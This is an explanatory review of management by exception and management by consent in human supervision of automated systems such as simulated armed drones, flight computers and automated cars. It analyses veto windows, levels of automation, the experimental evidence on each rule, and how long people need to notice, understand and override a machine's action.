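# Management by exception and the time a human supervisor has to veto an automated action

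## What is management by exception, and what is a veto window?

Management by exception is a way of dividing work between an automated system and its human supervisor. The system acts on its own, and the supervisor steps in only when something looks wrong. In the timed version, the system announces each action shortly before taking it, and the supervisor can cancel it until a set deadline. The veto window is the time between the announcement and that deadline. The main alternative is management by consent, in which the system proposes an action and carries it out only if the supervisor approves.

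A laboratory simulation of unmanned aircraft gives a concrete case. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had one person supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. In the most automated of their four settings the computer handled the weapons, and a cycle ran like this:

1. The computer checked the rules for the next action. To fire, an aircraft had to be at its assigned target, with its weapon armed, inside the time slot for that strike.
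2. Up to 30 seconds before the action, a box appeared beside that aircraft's timeline on the screen, yellow for arming and red for firing.
3. While the box was there, the supervisor could veto the action.
4. If no veto came, the aircraft armed or fired.

Two of these boxes appeared for every target. The same person was also re-planning routes around moving threats and answering commanders' questions in a chat window, so they could rarely give a box the full 30 seconds.

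### From the factory office to the cockpit

Management by exception is older than computers. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace it to writers on factory management, beginning with Henry Towne in 1886. Its best-known early advocate was Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911; first published as Taylor, 1903) describes a manager "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", who initials each one in the belief that this keeps him in touch with the business. Under Taylor's "exception principle", an assistant first goes through summary reports and marks whatever departs from past averages or from the standard, including both especially good and especially bad results. The manager can then review the state of the works in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day on policy.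 Taylor wrote that firms were already using the principle, mostly without seeing that it applied to the whole of management.

Taylor's manager had an easier job than the supervisor of a drone. An assistant had already picked out the exceptions, and the reports covered finished work, so reading them an hour late did little harm. The drone supervisor gets an announcement for every action and has to spot any bad one before the time to veto it runs out.

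Engineers took up the principle in the mid-1970s in research on supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine that has its own computer, watches its progress and intervenes now and then. Dekker and Woods recount that the computer fit easily into the role of Taylor's assistant, condensing the data and flagging the exceptions. In 1988 Earl Wiener, who studied automation in aircraft, summed up the principle as "leave the managers alone" as long as things go to plan.

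Dekker and Woods complain that this research confused two meanings of "exception". They call two aircraft on converging paths an anomaly, a departure from what the process should be doing. They reserve "exception" for a judgement that the people dealing with the anomaly, in this case the pilots, are handling it badly or soon will be. A computer can measure the distance between two aircraft fairly easily, but judging how well the pilots are handling the situation is much harder to automate. A supervisor with a veto has to make that harder kind of judgement, because they must check whether the machine's response fits the situation.

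The contrast between consent and exception comes from aviation. In the early 1990s Charles Billings, a human-factors researcher at NASA, described a range of roles for the airline pilot, from flying by hand to watching an aircraft that runs itself. Under management by consent, the automation pursues goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or critical procedure. His example was the Airbus A320, which would not start a programmed descent from cruising height until the pilot took an enabling action. Under management by exception, the automation can do everything the flight requires, and does it unless the pilot objects. Billings saw advantages in consent because it keeps pilots involved and aware of what the aircraft is about to do. He also worried that consent could become perfunctory, and thought nobody yet knew how to prevent that.

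Billings used "management by exception" to mean something broader than a timed veto. For example, a flight computer follows a programmed route, and the pilot can interrupt it. A timed veto adds an announcement of each action and a deadline for objecting.

### Ten levels, and what silence means

The standard scale for describing control between fully manual and fully automatic comes from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed machines that people operate from a distance to search the seabed and handle objects there. Divers were reaching their depth limits, and nobody could yet build a robot to do this work alone, so the practical course was to split it between operator and computer. Their ten-level scale sets out the ways of splitting a decision. The right-hand column below, added here, shows what happens when the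 person does nothing.

| Level | What the machine does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | No action |
| 4 | Recommends one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The machine acts |
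| 7 | Acts, then always reports what it did | The machine acts and reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | The machine acts without a report |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | The machine acts and may report |
| 10 | Selects and carries out everything without reference to the person | The machine acts |

Cummings and Mitchell match management by consent to level 5 and management by exception to level 6. At both levels, the machine selects an action and the supervisor can accept or refuse it. If the supervisor doesn't respond because they are distracted, undecided or out of the room, the machine doesn't act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. A supervisor who is unsure can keep checking at level 5, though this delays the action, whereas at level 6 they have only until the veto window closes. Silence at level 6 also doesn't show whether the supervisor studied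 the action and found it sound or never saw the prompt. Experiments on which rule leads to better judgement have had mixed results so far.

The same pair has other names outside aviation. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes "approval" authority, where a subordinate must wait for permission, from "override" authority, where the subordinate goes ahead unless the supervisor intervenes. Miller notes that the supervisor and subordinate may agree on a delay during which the subordinate waits for an objection. He warns that the objection may not come in time, and that a late intervention may itself destabilise the system.

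The wording of level 6 has changed since 1978. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original three-page table, where the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the condensed list that later writers copy, the human has only "a restricted time to veto". The newer wording fits a window of any length, but under the original wording, a system whose window is too short for a decision does not reach level 6. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the original table breaks each level down into functions, such as selecting, approving and starting an action, but includes no function for stopping one.

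The scale may also be missing a level. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), inserts a level 6.5 between the veto and the report afterwards. A machine can fall between the two by announcing an action and carrying it out at once, which leaves the person informed but unable to object. A veto window too short for anyone to use has much the same effect, whatever level the designers claim.

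### What one scale leaves out

Much of the criticism concerns how later writers used the scale. Johnson and colleagues point out that Sheridan and Verplank's title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", but others extended it to whole machines and whole teams. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

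A level of automation describes how much authority the machine has over a decision, but not how large the decision is. Miller adds two measures, how broad a task the supervisor hands over and how many resources go with it. A drone that proposes its next waypoint and a drone that proposes a whole mission can both be at level 6, but the second drone's supervisor has far more to check in each veto window.

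A single number also doesn't show which part of the work is automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each with its own level of automation. This matters for a veto because a supervisor may be able to veto the final step while relying on the machine to gather and filter all the evidence for judging it. Firing a weapon can also be automated at level 6 in a system that leaves plenty of other work to people. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the computer fired weapons under management by exception while the human still did the re-planning.

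Shneiderman's more basic objection is that a single line from human control to automation implies that any gain in one is a loss in the other. He thinks good design can provide plenty of both, so he draws them as two separate axes. He accepts that some devices, such as airbags and defensive weapons, must act too fast for anyone to intervene, and he places these at high automation and low human control. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that frameworks of levels predict how people will perform or help anyone design a system. Dekker and Woods add that the list of levels gives a supervisor no guidance on when to step in.

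These are good reasons not to describe a whole system as "level 6". They don't undermine the distinction between levels 5 and 6 for a single action, which is how Sheridan and Verplank meant it to be used.

### The parts of a timed veto

Take an invented case. A drone is about to fire, with a veto window of 30 seconds. The supervisor is typing a reply to headquarters when the red box appears, and notices it after 12 seconds. A cancellation needs 3 seconds to reach the drone and take effect. The usable time is the part of the window that remains for judgement:

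usable time = veto window − time to notice − time for a cancellation to take effect

That gives 30 − 12 − 3 = 15 seconds of usable time, half of what the designer provided. With the same delays, a 15-second window would leave no usable time. The supervisor could still press the cancel button on reflex, but would have no time to consider whether to. Usable time also varies between announcements, even when the window is fixed, because the time to notice one depends on what the supervisor was doing.

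The default action is what the system does if the supervisor doesn't respond. In the example, the drone proceeds with the strike. Its designers could instead have made it circle until the supervisor answered, or do something safer, such as fly home with its weapon disarmed. A countdown on a screen therefore doesn't show whether the system uses management by exception or management by consent. If the drone holds when the count reaches zero, the strike requires the supervisor's consent, and the countdown is the deadline for giving it.

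Suppose that friendly troops have moved into the target area earlier than planned, so firing would be wrong. If the supervisor fails to cancel, that is a missed veto. If the area is clear and the target is the right one, but the supervisor cancels anyway, that is a needless veto, and the drone may lose its only slot for the strike. Any measure of a supervisor's performance needs both counts, because a supervisor could avoid every missed veto by always cancelling, or every needless veto by never cancelling, without judging any of the actions.

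Approval is nominal when the supervisor would have given it, explicitly or by silence, whether the action was right or wrong. A supervisor who never saw the red box gives nominal approval. So does one who works under management by consent and clicks "approve" on every request out of habit, so requiring consent does not by itself prevent nominal approval. Nominal approval is hard to spot because the approved action is usually right. If 99 of a drone's 100 actions are right, a supervisor who sleeps through the shift misses only one veto. The 99 correct outcomes are not evidence that the supervisor exercised judgement. That depends on what the supervisor would have done if those actions had been wrong, which an ordinary log does not record.

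### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Debates about weapons mostly use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" instead. A human in the loop usually has to approve each action before the machine takes it, which is management by consent. A human on the loop watches the machine and can stop it, which is management by exception.

These terms are used loosely, though. Researchers call an experiment "human-in-the-loop" when it has live participants. Cummings and Mitchell describe their own study that way, although in its most automated setting the participants were on the loop in the weapons sense. "On the loop" is also imprecise, since it can describe both a supervisor who gets a 30-second warning before every shot and one who gets no warnings and has only a switch to shut the whole system down.

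## Do people judge better when they must approve than when they can only cancel?

The few relevant experiments had mixed results. In one, supervisors did better when they had to approve each action (management by consent). In another, there was almost no difference. The best-known experiment had no group working under management by consent.

Requiring approval may improve judgement by making supervisors look harder at what the machine proposes. Even if it doesn't, it prevents an action that the supervisor never noticed from going ahead.

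Suppose a supervisor notices 80 of every 100 announcements and recognises 90 per cent of the wrong actions they notice. Under management by exception, they cancel 72 of every 100 wrong actions. The other 28 go ahead, 20 because the supervisor never saw them and 8 because the supervisor saw them and thought they were fine. Under management by consent, only those 8 go ahead. The supervisor is no better at spotting wrong actions, but the machine now waits for approval. The drawback is that 20 of every 100 right actions also wait for an answer. If the supervisor notices every announcement, 10 of every 100 wrong actions go ahead under either rule.

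A fair test would have the same machine propose the same actions under both rules, with the same time to answer. It would also record which proposals the supervisor noticed, so that researchers could tell whether a gain came from closer attention or only from the change in what happens when the supervisor does not respond.

### The MIT experiment

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the full account of the drone simulation described earlier, which Cummings and Mitchell later turned into a journal article. Of the twelve participants, nine were military officers or in officer training, nine had some experience as pilots, and none had operated military drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each ran two 30-minute missions with four aircraft and 19 targets. The calm mission contained 7 unexpected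 changes, such as a new threat or target, and the busy one contained 13, sometimes two or three within a minute.

The experimenters put three people in each of four groups, which differed in how much the computer did:

- **Manual (level 1).** The computer showed schedules and deadlines as a table of text.
- **Passive (level 2).** It showed the same information as a coloured timeline.
- **Active (level 4).** It also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once, and suggested which strike to postpone.
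- **Super active (level 6).** It showed the timeline and handled the weapons itself, under management by exception.

Each target had a 10-second arming period followed by a 20-second firing period. Participants in the manual, passive and active groups had to press a button in time for each step. If they did nothing, the aircraft went on circling and the target survived. In the exception group, the computer followed the same rules of engagement but struck the target if the participant did nothing. The box announcing each step named the target and the action, and counted down the seconds left to veto it.

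Occasionally headquarters withdrew a target and sent a red message in the chat window with an alert sound. The calm mission had two chances to strike a withdrawn target by mistake, and the busy one had three. Participants who fired by hand only had to avoid pressing the buttons. Those in the exception group had to veto the strike or delete the target from the aircraft's route. The reason to object appeared in the chat window, not in the countdown box, so they had to connect the two.

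### Exception did well on the score

Mitchell and colleagues scored each mission from 0 to 1,000, based on targets destroyed and damage checks completed, with deductions for mistakes. The groups scored about the same in the calm mission. In the busy one, the exception group scored significantly higher than the active group (p = 0.032), but not the manual or passive groups. Over both missions, the effect of the level of automation fell just short of significance (p = 0.076). The exception group's aircraft spent the least time waiting for attention. Management by exception therefore performed at least as well as any alternative in the experiment.

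That result depends on how the strikes were scored. Destroying an average target earned 45 points before the total was rescaled, and destroying a withdrawn one lost 45, so one extra legitimate strike could make up for a wrongful one. An air force would be unlikely to accept that trade, particularly if the withdrawn target turned out to be a school or a friendly unit. The score mostly measured whether the right strikes happened on time, which clearly favours a computer that launches them automatically.

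The experiment also had no consent condition. Mitchell and colleagues left out levels 3 and 5 because they thought them similar to levels 4 and 6. But when they compared their results with earlier work, they treated the active group as the closest equivalent of management by consent. Cummings and Mitchell go further, writing that consent, in the form of this particular decision aid, "produced the worst performance".

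But the computer in the active group made proposals about the timetable and never asked participants to approve a strike. Participants could ask headquarters to postpone a strike, with almost no chance of success at the last minute and a very good chance 15 minutes ahead. The highlighted busy periods led them to try to fix the whole schedule at once, and they kept requesting delays while aircraft that needed attention circled or flew through threats. This is good evidence that a forecast of trouble can distract people from their immediate work, but it has little bearing on whether people judge better when they must approve an action than when they can only veto it.

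The experiment is best read as a comparison between firing by hand and watching a computer fire.

### Eight wrong firings

Across all 24 missions, participants destroyed eight targets that headquarters had withdrawn, seven in the busy missions and one in the calm ones, a significant difference (p = 0.034). If every participant had encountered every planned withdrawal, there would have been 36 chances for a wrong firing in the busy missions and 24 in the calm ones, giving rates of about 19 per cent and 4 per cent. The real number of chances depended on how each participant flew.

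The level of automation made no significant difference (p = 0.878). If the level had no effect, differences at least this large would turn up by chance about 88 per cent of the time. With three people in each group and eight errors in total, only a very large difference could have shown up, so the result is not evidence that the levels are equally safe.

The manual group had the most wrong firings, followed by the exception group, with the passive and active groups tied for the fewest. Because the manual group had more, the exception group had at most three of the seven wrong firings in the busy mission. Mitchell and colleagues also count 13 occasions on which the exception group correctly stopped a strike. Its three members had five planned withdrawals each, or 15 in total, which leaves about two missed vetoes. On that rough count, the exception group got 2 of 15 wrong and the other nine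 participants together got 6 of 45 wrong, which is 13 per cent in both cases. One more missed veto would raise the exception group's rate to 20 per cent, so the ranking is weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

In their summary, Mitchell and colleagues write that aircraft under management by exception "erroneously destroyed a friendly target" more often, but in the body of the report these are targets that an order had removed from the mission. Participants had to receive the order, remember it and act on it. They did not have to recognise a friendly unit on a screen, which is a different skill and probably a harder one to support with software. In this experiment, the computer could have checked its own list of targets against the withdrawal message.

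Mitchell and colleagues also call every wrong firing an error of commission, meaning that someone took a wrong action. That fits the participants who pressed the arm and fire buttons themselves, but a participant in the exception group erred by failing to act while the computer armed and then fired.

### Was it automation bias?

Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the exception group suffered from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. In their view, these participants had the best grasp of the current situation but still destroyed more withdrawn targets than the passive and active groups, so they were "content to let the computer take care of" the weapons. Cummings and Mitchell therefore conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable where a wrong action would have very serious consequences, such as releasing a weapon,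 but may suit reconnaissance.

The manual group's results are the main problem for this explanation. Its members armed and fired every weapon themselves, so they had no automated strike to accept, yet they struck withdrawn targets more often than any other group. Whatever caused their errors could have caused the exception group's errors too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest two explanations for the manual group's errors. One is that the participants had settled into a routine of scanning the screens, which kept their workload manageable but became automatic, and concentrating on keeping it up made them more prone to wrong firings. The other is that there was usually little time between the order to abort and the scheduled strike, which was true for every group.

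The claim that the exception group understood the situation best is less well supported than it appears. To measure situation awareness, Mitchell and colleagues asked 12 questions per mission in the chat window, such as how many targets were due in the next five minutes. They also had observers rate each mission on four signs of awareness. The two measures did not agree, so they dropped the questions and kept the ratings. Cummings and Mitchell report the same significance values but attribute them to the chat questions.

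The scoring of how well participants understood the current situation favoured the exception group. Observers based the score on how often aircraft blundered into threats and how long they circled at targets because the participant had lost track of them. Aircraft often circled because the participant forgot to arm and fire, which could not happen in the exception group because the computer did it. The score therefore partly reflected the computer firing on time rather than human awareness. If the exception group did not understand more than the others, its wrong firings need no special explanation.

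The experimenters measured spare mental capacity by how long participants took to answer chat questions, and the exception group was no quicker than the manual group. Mitchell and colleagues attributed this to the effort of keeping track of events without taking part in them. If they are right, the exception group's problem was overload at least as much as complacency.

Participants used the countdown box for only 5 of the 13 correct cancellations. In the other 8 they deleted the target from the aircraft's route, which took more steps but removed the source of the order. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants understood the problem and were not trusting the automation too much, but they also take the wrong firings as a sign that the same people were complacent. To reconcile these readings, they suggest that participants saw routes as their own job and weapons as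 the computer's, and so were reluctant to interfere with a strike. This is plausible and worth testing, but three people are too few to establish it.

Automation bias is still a possible explanation. The experimenters recorded mouse clicks, messages and occasional pictures of the screen, but not where participants were looking, so they couldn't tell whether participants looked for the withdrawal order before letting a strike go ahead. A simpler explanation, which fits all four groups, is that people can overlook an order that arrives while they are doing other work, whether they must approve a strike or can only cancel it.

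The 8 deletions also matter for the design of a veto, because most of the successful stops did not use the countdown box. A supervisor who can change the plan as soon as a reason to object arises has less need for a last chance to cancel 30 seconds before the shot.

### Two Air Force studies

Earlier work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory did include a consent condition. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated aircraft under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. The computer's suggestions were always right for some participants and right 95 per cent of the time for the others, and nobody knew in advance which version they had. Participants performed clearly better under consent than under either manual control or exception. The effect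 of the rule on their ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust varied with the number of aircraft and the accuracy of the suggestions.

This is the best experimental support for management by consent, but it is modest. The sample was as small as MIT's, and only some participants saw any wrong suggestions, which made up about one in twenty of the suggestions they saw. Much of the advantage was in how efficiently people completed the mission, which can improve even if they get no better at catching errors.

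Later researchers disagree about the findings of the follow-up study, *Exploring Automation Issues in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2004). Cummings and Mitchell report no difference between management by consent and management by exception. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, reports higher workload and poorer performance under management by exception. Both accounts are unlikely to be right about the same measure, so the study is weak support for either side. Neither account gives the length of the veto window in the 2002 or the 2004 study. Without it, a poor result for management by exception could mean that the rule is bad or only that the window was too short.

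Cummings and Mitchell also object to both studies because the Air Force researchers assigned a single level of automation to flying the drone, navigating it and managing its mission, when each task can have its own level. A participant who did better under consent might, for example, have benefited from approving route changes but not from approving attacks. The MIT group therefore kept the automation of flight and navigation constant and varied only the support for managing the mission.

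*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises several of the laboratory's later, broader experiments on automation levels. In one, people planned new routes for one or three aircraft at three levels of automation. They took longest when automation was high, because they were checking an aid that they knew could be wrong. High automation saves a supervisor time only if they don't check it, or if the display makes checking quick.

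In other experiments from the same programme, participants first divided new tasks among aircraft and then re-routed the aircraft to carry them out. They worked faster when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A follow-up with a heavier workload also found better performance when the levels matched. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which a person acts on a mistaken belief about what the automation is currently set to do. None of these experiments compared consent with exception, but a system that uses both could lead to the same kind of error. A supervisor might not respond to an action, thinking it needs approval, when the system will carry it out unless someone cancels it.

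### A direct comparison with a 15-second timer

The cleanest comparison of the two rules is Reynolds's master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which later became a journal article, Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*. The participants were 24 students, eight each from flight training, air traffic control and human factors. Each student worked under both rules, in random order, so differences between students could not be mistaken for differences between rules.

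The simulated aircraft followed a fixed route and took 15 pictures of vehicles on the ground. Software drew a red box around the vehicles it judged to be threats, with 80 per cent accuracy, and the participant corrected any mistakes by clicking on vehicles. Under consent, each picture waited until the participant accepted or rejected it. Under exception, the computer processed the picture after 15 seconds unless the participant did so first. A hold button restarted the 15 seconds. Meanwhile, participants had to respond to intruding aircraft and a warning light by typing in a code.

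Reynolds expected greater accuracy under consent and faster work under exception. Neither appeared:

| Measure | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures handled correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Average time per picture | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Average time to deal with the warning light | 8.4 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

None of these differences was significant, nor were the differences in participants' ratings of workload and situation awareness. The participants were clearly checking the software, since they would have been only about 80 per cent accurate if they had accepted all its choices.

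A small study can miss a real difference. This one was small, but it compared each person's accuracy under both conditions, which makes it fairly precise. The variance that Reynolds reports gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy of about two percentage points either side of zero. A large effect on this task is therefore unlikely. A moderate one is still possible, because participants made errors on only about 4.5 per cent of pictures, and two points would be nearly half of that.

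The two rules produced such similar results because the timer was long. Participants needed under 4 seconds for a picture and had 15, with the option of more. Most of them must have answered long before the computer could act, so in practice they made the same decisions in the same way under both rules. The rules also give the same result in the example at the start of this section when the supervisor notices everything. In the thesis, having to approve each picture did not make people noticeably better at judging them, which the arithmetic in the example could not have shown. With a 5-second timer or three times as many pictures, the default action would have mattered more, and the result might well have been different.

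The accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error, since a picture counted as handled incorrectly whether a wrong selection was left in place or a right one was changed. The two rules could therefore have the same accuracy even if one produced more missed vetoes and the other more needless vetoes. The MIT experiment has a similar gap, since it measured wrong firings but not legitimate strikes that participants vetoed.

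Professional background made no significant difference either. The flight students averaged 97.5 per cent, the human factors students 98.0 and the air traffic control students 91.1. These gaps are much wider than the gap between the rules, but with eight people in each group they could be due to chance.

Another comparison is harder to interpret because it defines consent differently. Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi (2009), in *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio*, tested the two rules with different numbers of aircraft per person. In their study, the operator selects the task under consent, and the computer selects it under exception. Any difference in performance may therefore come from who selected the task rather than from whether the machine had to wait for approval.

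### Approval under time pressure

Billings worried that pilots might come to give their consent without much thought. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, tested how well consent works when something is wrong with what the pilot is approving. They had 30 airline pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, while in others the instruction was sound but the flight computer was about to carry it out inappropriately.

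The pilots often failed to notice faults, especially under time pressure, and so approved actions they should have refused. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the computer would carry out the instruction, and worst when it would do more than they expected. Suppose a pilot is asked to approve a new height, but the computer will also change the aircraft's speed. Checking the height would not reveal the change of speed, so the pilot could find the height correct and approve both changes unknowingly.

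The pilots were professionals doing a familiar kind of task, and the machine could not proceed without their approval. Their mistake was to give that approval, not to stay silent. A consent rule guarantees that someone responds, but not that they understand what they are approving. The MIT manual group is a more extreme case, because its members pressed two separate buttons to destroy targets they had been told to leave alone.

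Olson and Sarter's study had no management-by-exception condition, so it doesn't show that a veto would have worked better. Under management by exception, the same pilots would presumably have missed the same faults, and any fault they never looked at would also have gone through. The study does undermine the assumption that management by consent is a safe baseline and that only management by exception needs defending.

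Reynolds cites 1998 work by Olson and Sarter in which airline pilots generally preferred management by consent, but leaned towards management by exception when the workload was high, the task was complex or time was short. This is understandable, since an approval is one more thing to do. But in these conditions a supervisor is also likely to notice an announcement late and have little usable time left to judge it, so pilots' preferences are a poor guide to when a veto will work.

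### What the choice rests on

The case for management by consent rests more on what happens when the supervisor doesn't respond than on any proven improvement in judgement. If a supervisor is likely to miss announcements, and an unwanted action would do much more harm than a delayed one, consent is safer even if people judge no better under it. If supervisors see everything and have ample time, as in the thesis, the choice matters much less. If they can't work out in time what an action will do, neither rule will help.

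The experiments leave considerable doubt because most participants were students or junior officers with at most a few hours of training, no strike was real, and wrong actions were far more common than they would be in a working system. The table lists the main studies.

| Study | Design | Veto window | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | 12 people, three at each of four levels, four armed aircraft | Up to 30 seconds before each arming and firing | Exception scored at least as well as any other level; no significant difference in wrong firings | No consent condition, and only eight wrong firings |
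| Ruff, Narayanan and Draper | 12 people, manual control, consent and exception, one to four aircraft | Not given in the later accounts | Consent performed best | Few wrong suggestions to catch; one level of automation for every part of the work |
| Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues | Follow-up comparison of consent and exception | Not given in the later accounts | No difference, or exception worse, depending on the account | Conflicting accounts of the result |
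| Olson and Sarter | 30 airline pilots, eight descents, consent only | None, since pilots had to approve | Pilots often approved faulty actions, especially under time pressure | No exception condition |
| Reynolds | 24 students, each working under both rules, 15 pictures per mission | 15 seconds, which the participant could restart | Accuracy of 95.5% under consent and 95.6% under exception | Participants needed only about 4 seconds, so the timer seldom mattered |

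## How long does a sound veto take?

A person can react to a warning in two or three seconds. Understanding an unfamiliar situation well enough to judge a machine's decision takes longer, often 10 to 20 seconds or more. Most of the measurements come from studies that timed thousands of drivers taking back control from automated cars. A supervisor with a veto has a different job, so these times are a guide to how long each step takes, not a recommended veto window.

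### The steps of a veto

Take the drone from the earlier example, which is about to fire just as friendly troops enter the target area. To stop it for a good reason, the supervisor has to:

1. notice the red box;
2. find the map or camera view for the right drone;
3. work out where the drone, the target and the troops are, and where they are heading;
4. look for evidence that the computer did not use, such as a radio message about the troops;
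5. decide whether the strike should go ahead;
6. press the cancel button.

The cancellation then has to reach the drone and take effect. The usable time is the window minus the time taken to notice and to cancel. In that time, the supervisor has to find the view, understand the situation, check it and decide.

A veto is worth having because the supervisor can check the proposal against evidence from outside the computer's data. A supervisor who looks only at the computer's data will usually agree with the computer, because those data led to the proposal. The check for outside evidence may also take the longest, since the supervisor may have to look in another system or ask another person. Driving experiments don't measure how long this check takes, because a driver can see most of the relevant evidence through the windscreen and in the mirrors.

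The delay between a veto and its effect is easy to overlook. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, analysed 6,206 occasions on which drivers on ordinary roads took over from driver-assistance systems. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the shortest time left before impact was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. Where drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Every machine has such a delay, and engineers can measure it before they set the veto window.

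### Reacting takes two or three seconds

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of reaction times. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Take-over time here means the time from a take-over request or the appearance of a hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies gave 520 average times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

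Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of each one:

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |
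| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Request could be anticipated | −0.54 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, sound or vibration, and anticipation are each based on five or fewer studies. The effect of practice matters most for a veto, because participants in an experiment expect something to happen and often go through it several times, while a working supervisor may not have seen a wrong action for months.

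People take longer when they have more time, so 2.72 seconds is not a fixed human limit. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers with 3 seconds' warning took over after 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds' warning after 3.04. In another experiment, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over.

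These averages also leave out people who never responded. That is a technical detail in reaction-time research, but it matters more for a veto, where the most important failure is a supervisor not responding at all.

A more recent review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), broadly supports these findings. It cites records of 1,143 take-overs in real cars from four manufacturers, with averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. Take-over times are also typically right-skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a minority taking much longer. A designer who allows only the average take-over time will leave slower drivers without enough time.

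Studies disagree about how urgency and other traffic affect take-over time. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had to allow for other traffic. A newer analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, found the opposite on both points. It also linked faster take-overs to harder braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. The faster take-overs may not have caused those crashes, because drivers tend to react fastest when a crash is already close.

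Some cars give the driver too little time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two cars whose systems asked the driver to take over only about half a second before the car left its lane. That is shorter than the average takeover time in any of the 520 conditions.

### Understanding takes longer

A driver can grip the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a simulator study that timed drivers' first steps after a request to take over. They looked away from their other task in about 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel in 1.5 and checked a mirror in about 3.

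One experiment measured how quickly people understand a traffic scene. Thirty-four people watched animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway seen from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars around them. After each clip, they placed the cars on a view from above and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. They placed the cars more accurately, in number and position, after longer clips, but this improvement levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Their accuracy about speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

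People therefore learn where an object is before they learn where it is heading. A supervisor judging a strike needs to know both, because a truck outside the target area now may be inside it when the weapon lands.

Tan and Zhang (2022), in *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers' situation awareness*, tested longer warnings, ranging from 6 to 60 seconds. Thirty people played a mobile game while a simulated car drove them along a freeway, and had to take over before their exit. When a participant took over, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked about the surroundings. Awareness improved with longer warnings up to between 16 and 30 seconds, then levelled off. Beyond that, participants kept delaying the take-over as the warning lengthened to 60 seconds, but understood no more. Others took over before they had understood enough.

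People can sometimes make a good decision without a full picture of the scene. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, showed 32 people driving clips, some of which ended with a stationary car ahead. Participants then had up to 5 seconds to choose between steering left, steering right, braking and doing nothing. In the clips where steering right was the only way to avoid a crash, 31 per cent of those who chose correctly did not place a car in the blocked left lane when they later reconstructed the scene. They may have forgotten that car, or noticed only that the right lane was free. Tests that ask people to reconstruct a whole scene may therefore overstate the time they need for one decision.

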